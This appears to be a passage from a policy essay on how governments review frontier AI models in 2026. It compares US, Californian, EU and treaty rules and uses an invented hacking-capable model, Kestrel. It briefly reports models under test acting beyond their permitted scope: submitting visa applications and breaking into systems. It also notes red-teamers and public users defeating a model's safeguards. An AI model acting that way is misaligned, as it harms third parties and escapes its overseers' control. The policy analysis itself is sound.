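The administration soon reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried a Reuters account of a Telegraph report, published on 11 October, that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models. Britain had no legal right to the models before or after the reversal. AISI has no contract to bargain over, as a government buying a weapon would, so it depends on the goodwill of the developers and, as the events of September showed, of the US government.

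### Incident reports, auditors and three bills

On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to report security incidents involving their models and fix them. A day earlier, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the task force described reporting as a national security obligation but specified no penalty for failing to report. Companies may take the instruction seriously anyway, given the export controls in June.

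The task force adopted its charter the following week (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it agreed with company leaders on deadlines for four central goals of a nonbinding accord. One goal is for companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors could provide some of the outside checking that the June order lacks, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

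Congress could write these arrangements into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers could remain almost as unsure as they are now about what would get a model blocked.

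Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would involve the government most directly inside AI companies. It would station government evaluators there, who could examine models during development, before the 30-day review would begin. It would also allow limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would help a company whose database an AI agent had entered. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice the time between the announcement of Mythos and the publication of these proposals.

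### California and the European Union

California relies on disclosure rather than state approval of models. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

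*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check what they claim. It presents the law's main benefit as evidence for later policy, and reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Letting companies design their own practices makes sense when nobody knows which safeguards work, but a company could comply with the law by writing a weak framework and following it faithfully.

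SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the European Union's rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to count. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so many of them might not have qualified. Yet regulators recognized the problem from the number of similar cases at four companies.

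The EU's AI Act puts more binding duties on developers. Providers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

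The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power the American order does not grant. But developers evaluate their own models and do not need the Commission's approval before putting them on the market. The Commission intervenes if it finds a problem. It is uncertain whether the Commission will use its strongest powers against American companies. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

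Few other countries have gone as far. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own and found that only the EU legally requires companies to evaluate the models they build. Just 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI could act on their findings.

### Three invented models

The U.S. federal, Californian and European rules also select models differently. The NSA's test measures hacking ability. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, a threshold ten times lower. The table applies these rules to three invented models from a large American company that sells in Europe.

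| Invented model | US framework | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, excellent at hacking | Covered if it passes the NSA's classified threshold | Not covered | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| Open weights, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, excellent at hacking | Excluded | Covered | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| Closed, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, poor at hacking but able to help design toxins | Doubtful, because the order's test measures hacking | Covered | Presumed to carry systemic risk |

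A compute threshold is easy to apply because the developer knows roughly how many operations training used before testing the model. It becomes less useful as training methods improve, since a company can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. A capability test avoids this problem but covers only the abilities it measures. The toxin model is an example of this limit, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements with developers.

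### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 16 of its 2024 convention on AI requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must require, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and again after a significant modification. Parties must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

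Article 16 is unusual because it puts pre-use testing in a treaty about civilian technology. Unlike Article 36, it also explicitly covers updates. But "where appropriate" lets a government decide that a particular system needs no test, and parties have some choice over how they address the risks from private companies. Schwab and colleagues found that the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty included none from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, so China had no part in the text. The United States signed the convention in 2024, but a signature alone does not bind it to carry out Article 16.

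### Between civilian and military review

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. Article 36 covers only warfare. Together, these rules seem to leave the review of civilian AI to civilian regulators and the review of AI for war to military lawyers.

General-purpose models don't fit this division well. Suppose a company sells the same model to the public and to a European army that uses it to propose targets. The model is not exclusively military, so the company still has to evaluate it for systemic risk under the EU AI Act. That evaluation may show whether the model helps people make weapons, but it doesn't have to measure how often the model mistakes civilians for fighters. The army's state should measure this in an Article 36 review, if it accepts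 that the software is a means of warfare.

Some uses fall outside both the EU Act and Article 36. If an intelligence service used the model in peacetime to choose people for surveillance, the Act's national security exclusion would apply, and Article 36 would not, because such surveillance is not warfare. Human rights law would still limit what the service could do, but neither the Act nor Article 36 would require it to test the model first.

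Three days after the June order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which governs the US government's own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service describes it as guidance for speeding up the use of AI in national security. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are controllable and operate within applicable law. But military lawyers may not review every model, because the American rules on weapons reviews are narrow. A general-purpose model could pass the NSA's hacking test and go straight to analysts who choose targets, without anyone having measured its errors in that job.

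## Whether weapons review or a Martens clause could serve as a model for AI review

Governments have formally reviewed new weapons since 1974, but frontier AI models for only a few years. The table compares the two kinds of review on eight points to help assess whether civilian officials could copy the older system.

| Point | Article 36 review of a weapon | Civilian review of a frontier model in 2026 |
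|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new weapon, means or method of warfare | Hacking ability in the US framework, training compute in California and the EU |
| Reviewer | The state that wants the weapon | Government testers in the US, mainly the developer in California and the EU |
| Timing | From the study stage onwards | Mostly when the model is nearly ready for release |
| Standard | All international law that binds the state | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
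| Conditions | Limits on use, or changes to the design | Extra guardrails, or release to selected partners |
| Repeat review | After a material change, at least | Unclear for updates under the US order |
| Openness | Results mostly secret, some procedures public | US framework secret, summaries public in California |
| Consequence of failure | Other rules forbid using the weapon, but no outside body enforces the finding | Export controls in the US, restriction or recall in the EU |

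Civilian officials have little to learn from the military about openness. They already attach conditions to models, as they did when Anthropic added guardrails to Fable. The two systems differ most in their standards, because weapons reviewers apply rules that states have already agreed on, while AI reviewers mostly have to invent theirs.

### An invented model under Article 36

Suppose an American company is training Kestrel, a closed general-purpose model that will turn out to be exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks. Training takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's threshold. The company hopes to sell Kestrel to ten million subscribers. The government also wants it, to defend its own networks and perhaps to attack others. Congress has passed a law that copies Article 36 almost word for word but replaces "weapon, means or method of warfare" with "frontier model".

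The law covers Kestrel because Kestrel is a new model. Congress did not have to predict that a model of this size would be good at hacking, and the company cannot avoid review by staying under a compute threshold. Reviewers would have to look at many harmless models, but they could deal with most of them quickly by filing a short note, as British lawyers do for a new radio.

Starting the review early is also useful, although a reviewer can learn only so much before training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to regulate models by their capabilities but settle for computing power, because nobody can confidently predict what an untrained model will be able to do. The reviewer can still require a sealed test environment and send someone to check that it is sealed. That might have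 prevented several of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing.

*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), an Australian case study, reports that Article 36 weapons reviews typically come late in the acquisition process, which leaves little room to change the design. An AI law should therefore require review before training, before any test with network access, and before release.

Once Kestrel is trained, testers find that it can take control of 40 of 100 simulated company networks. Under Article 36 the reviewer can set conditions instead of simply approving or banning the model. She could approve it for vetted security teams, require the company to log what those teams do, and refuse general release for now. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a helpful kind of refusal, in which the reviewer lists the corrections that would let a weapon pass next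 time.

The government's own use of Kestrel needs conditions as well. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes a hypothetical network-defence system that has passed a public review modelled on Article 36. The system may not disrupt or destroy anything outside the state's own networks, legislators review its logged actions every 30 days, and an operator can shut it down at any time. Similar conditions would work for Kestrel as long as it runs on servers that the company or the government controls. If the company published the weights, the conditions would not bind anyone who downloaded them.

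### Misuse is not normal use

Article 36 reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use. The developer of Kestrel, an AI model, expects customers to use it to find and patch holes in their own software. A customer who used it to shut down a hospital would be misusing it, so a reviewer who followed the Article 36 rule could approve Kestrel without considering such attacks, which are the main reason to worry about it.

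Congress would do better to change the test to reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse, and to have skilled testers try to defeat the safeguards, than to stretch the word "expected" to cover misuse. If one subscriber in 100,000 wants to attack somebody, ten million subscribers include a hundred such people, so some misuse is practically certain. But weapons lawyers leave out the crimes soldiers commit with rifles, even though it is equally certain that some soldiers will commit them.

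A drawback of this testing is that it never really ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. The failure of hired testers to break a model is therefore weak evidence that ten million subscribers would also fail.

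Stronger safeguards also get in the way of honest customers. An engineer who checks her own hospital's network and a criminal who attacks it may type the same commands, so a model that refuses one will often refuse the other. The company could verify who its customers are, but small hospitals with no security staff might then be the last to get access.

### No rule says how much hacking ability is too much

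Article 36 contains no standard of its own. According to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), Australia's reviewers compare an autonomous weapon's expected use with the prohibitions and restrictions in international humanitarian law. Kestrel's reviewer could not do the same, because no treaty or customary rule limits how good a civilian model may be at hacking. The chemical and biological weapons treaties would help if Kestrel designed toxins for an attacker, but they don't cover breaking into networks.

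Without a shared standard, the result can depend on who does the scoring. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* scored its hypothetical defence system at about 0.91 on a scale of human control, enough to pass for mixed civilian and military targets but not for purely civilian ones. Three independent raters then scored the same system below the pass mark. The paper calls this result its weakest claim.

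Nuclear regulators solved a similar problem by setting a numerical safety goal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the American goal that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage. Such a figure would be useful for Kestrel. But while engineers can study how often pumps and valves fail, nobody has comparable data on how often criminals use a new AI model to disable a hospital.

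The best available repair is a limit on something testers can count. Congress could, for example, forbid general release of any model that takes over more than 5% of simulated networks with up-to-date software. Kestrel, at 40%, is clearly over the limit. A weaker model that took over 3 of 100 networks would be a harder case, because the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Testers would need to try it on many more networks before they could say its true rate was under 5%.

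Any such number is partly arbitrary, since nobody can show that 5% is safe and 6% is not. The limit would also catch some models that do little harm in practice, because real companies have staff who notice intruders. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. And the limit would miss whatever the simulation leaves out, such as talking an employee into handing over a password.

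### The government wants the model too

Article 36 lets the state that wants a weapon decide whether it is lawful. Kestrel's home government has at least as strong an interest in the outcome of a review, because its intelligence agencies want the model, its economy gains from the sales, and many of the networks at risk are abroad. If the review finds that Kestrel can open a router that is common in Brazil, an agency that spies on Brazil might prefer not to disclose this.

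Outside auditors would fix part of this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent checks on whether companies follow their own safety rules, which is often unclear from outside. Such an auditor could discover that Kestrel's developer had skipped a promised test, but could not easily discover that the government had hidden the result of a classified one.

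Scholefield and colleagues want the AI safety institutes of different countries to recognise each other's results, because each institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country. Recognition alone would leave the home government in control of the evidence, so a foreign institute should also be able to choose some of the tests and observe them.

This repair is the most politically difficult. The foreign officials would learn which holes Kestrel had found, and their own intelligence agencies could use them. In September 2026 the White House did not want even Britain to test American models first. An ally is the easiest partner to accept, but a British signature would hardly reassure China about an American model.

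An AI review adapted from Article 36 would keep its procedure and little else. The procedure is still worth copying because it requires someone to examine every new model from an early stage and allows them to attach conditions. A standard for judging models and an independent check would have to come from a new law or agreement.

### A residual clause for AI

Whatever states write into an AI agreement, they will leave something out. The Martens clause was a response to the same problem, and lawyers still propose it for new treaties. ABILA Study Group on Crimes Against Humanity's *Martens Clause* (2025), from the American Branch of the International Law Association, recommends one for the preamble of a planned treaty on crimes against humanity. In 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a version that protects the environment in connection with armed conflict. An AI version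 might read:

> In cases this agreement does not cover, people remain under the protection of customary international law, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and no party may treat the lack of a rule in this agreement as permission.

Suppose the agreement regulates only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models that help people make biological weapons. Kestrel is in neither group. The clause's last words prevent the American government from arguing that the negotiators knew about hacking, chose to leave it out and therefore accepted it.

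The Martens clause's reference to custom is also useful. The ABILA Study Group on Crimes Against Humanity notes that many delegates worry that a new treaty could hold back the development of customary law, and offers the clause as one answer. This worry applies strongly to AI because states still disagree about whether they must take care to prevent cyber intrusions from their territory, and a narrow AI agreement could give a reluctant government an excuse to treat the question as settled.

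The Martens clause's principles of humanity and public conscience would be less help to anyone worried about Kestrel. Shutting down a hospital is inhumane, but the company is only selling software that somebody might use to do it. Even if a poll showed that most people fear AI hackers, it would not settle whether the company may sell Kestrel to 200 vetted banks. In Articles of War, Rob observes that lawyers who treat the Martens clause as a rule of conduct seldom clarify what it requires. Kestrel's developer could not learn from the clause how many customers it is allowed to have.

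A Martens clause for AI would have to be vague to cover abilities that nobody has thought of yet. Whether that vagueness is acceptable depends on how states use the clause. Fining companies under it would be unfair, and a government could use it against any foreign model that was selling too well. The vagueness would do little damage if governments used the clause only to stop each other from arguing that whatever a treaty doesn't prohibit is allowed.

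A modest clause like that also needs a procedure. The agreement could require a government to notify the other parties when it learns of a serious capability the agreement doesn't cover, and to keep the model from general release for 60 days while they meet. Kestrel's first users would then be network defenders. The procedure would delay some models that prove harmless by two months, and the notice would reveal what the model can do to every party, including hostile ones.

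### How proposed agreements deal with surprises

Several people have drafted or outlined AI agreements, and they differ most in who may change the rules when something unexpected happens.

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence because it expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. The agreement bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval above 10²². Training Kestrel would take fifty times the ban's limit. The ban is a blunt way to deal with unforeseen abilities because it prevents the training that might produce them, and hospitals and banks would lose Kestrel's benefits as a result.

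The draft is much more flexible about its own numerical limits. Its technical body tests the models that parties may still train, and can order a pause if a training run shows worrying abilities. In an emergency, the head of that body can lower the compute limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China, approves it. This process would be much faster than the 27 months states took to add Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules.

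Amendments to the treaty take effect when the Executive Council agrees on them, so two governments could rewrite it for everyone else. Many states would find such a treaty hard to sign, although a rule that needed 190 ratifications would arrive too late to be useful.

A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about four years, which is below the level where monitoring starts. If the factor were six, this would take about two and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and lets the technical body change what is forbidden.

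Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder, conditional treaty. AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and could add other measures. They would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, states would have to make sure that development stopped. If Kestrel had been above the threshold, an institute could have caught its hacking ability halfway through training. The proposal also covers misuse, which Article 36 leaves out, and military models, which the EU's AI Act leaves out.

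It is flexible because the phrase "unacceptable risk" needs no list of dangerous abilities. But the institutes would have to agree on what is unacceptable, and they can only find what they test for. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge the limits of testing, quoting Britain's institute, which has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They would therefore also let institutes demand a safety case, in which the developer must argue from evidence that the risk is low enough. This moves the burden of proof to the company, which is sensible when the reviewers don't know what to look for.

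In a framework convention, states first agree on general duties and a regular meeting, and leave the difficult questions to detailed protocols added later. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this suits a technology whose abilities and best remedies are uncertain, because a detailed treaty written in haste could be hard to amend for decades. Their main worry is delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN's climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after.

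The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the hopeful precedent. It was adopted about two and a half years after its parent convention but took effect only four months after the convention did. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced its laser protocol within months of the American change of policy, but has produced no protocol on autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks. If regulating Kestrel's hacking ability required a protocol, the outcome would depend on whether any powerful state objected.

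Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention to limit the delay. It would contain firm rules wherever states already agree, and a list of protocols that they must negotiate, possibly with deadlines. Protocols could be added to the list later to deal with problems nobody foresaw. This is probably the most realistic of the designs for a large group of states, but they could negotiate by the deadline and still not agree.

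Finke studies what happens when an agreement's limits turn out to be unnecessary or a country outside it catches up. He looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set rules for how a dissatisfied state may leave. For AI, he recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out what would make it safe to relax the limits.

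His comparison of possible conditions shows why he leaves them until later. A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is a more accurate sign, but harder for rival governments to agree on. Requiring an absence of AI accidents has some appeal, but somebody could cause an accident to keep the limits in place.

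The drafts also differ in what happens when the parties deadlock. Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties accept the new conditions or agree on a two-year extension, so a government that wants to end the limits can refuse both. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, loosening a limit requires the consent of both the United States and China, so the limit stays in place if they deadlock. If the danger is extinction, the second arrangement is safer, but it may also keep a government from ever joining.

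Withdrawal involves the same choice. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members need time to respond if an outsider builds one. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, and the departing state would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or disable them. A government that feared falling behind would want Finke's terms for itself and the stricter terms for its rivals.

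### The case for licensing at home

AI review may not need international law. Most leading developers are in the United States, and Congress could require a licence for models like Kestrel without any other government's agreement. A licensing statute can include a clear standard, fines for companies that ignore it and a right to appeal to a court. The Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's models off the public market in June 2026, when the CCW's parties were still months from agreeing even to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons.

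National rules may also converge without a treaty. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that South Korean rules, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill all single out models at around 10²⁶ operations. It also finds support in China, the United Arab Emirates and the EU for testing models before release. It argues that civil aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow practical measures rather than a comprehensive regime. This is a good argument for starting with national rules, but the piece counts voluntary company frameworks alongside laws, which makes the agreement look firmer than it is.

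The usual objection is that competitors would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would do so in around six months if the United States paused alone, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. This is a serious problem for a long halt but a much weaker objection to licensing, because a 30-day review uses up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and less if the reviewers start during training.

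Domestic licensing is therefore the better first step, and a country that waits for a treaty before it reviews Kestrel is making a mistake. But domestic licensing has limits, because an American licensing office answers to Americans. It may approve a model once American banks have patched their software, even if nobody has warned hospitals in Nairobi. It also has no authority over a Chinese or French company that trains an equally capable model seven months later and publishes the weights.
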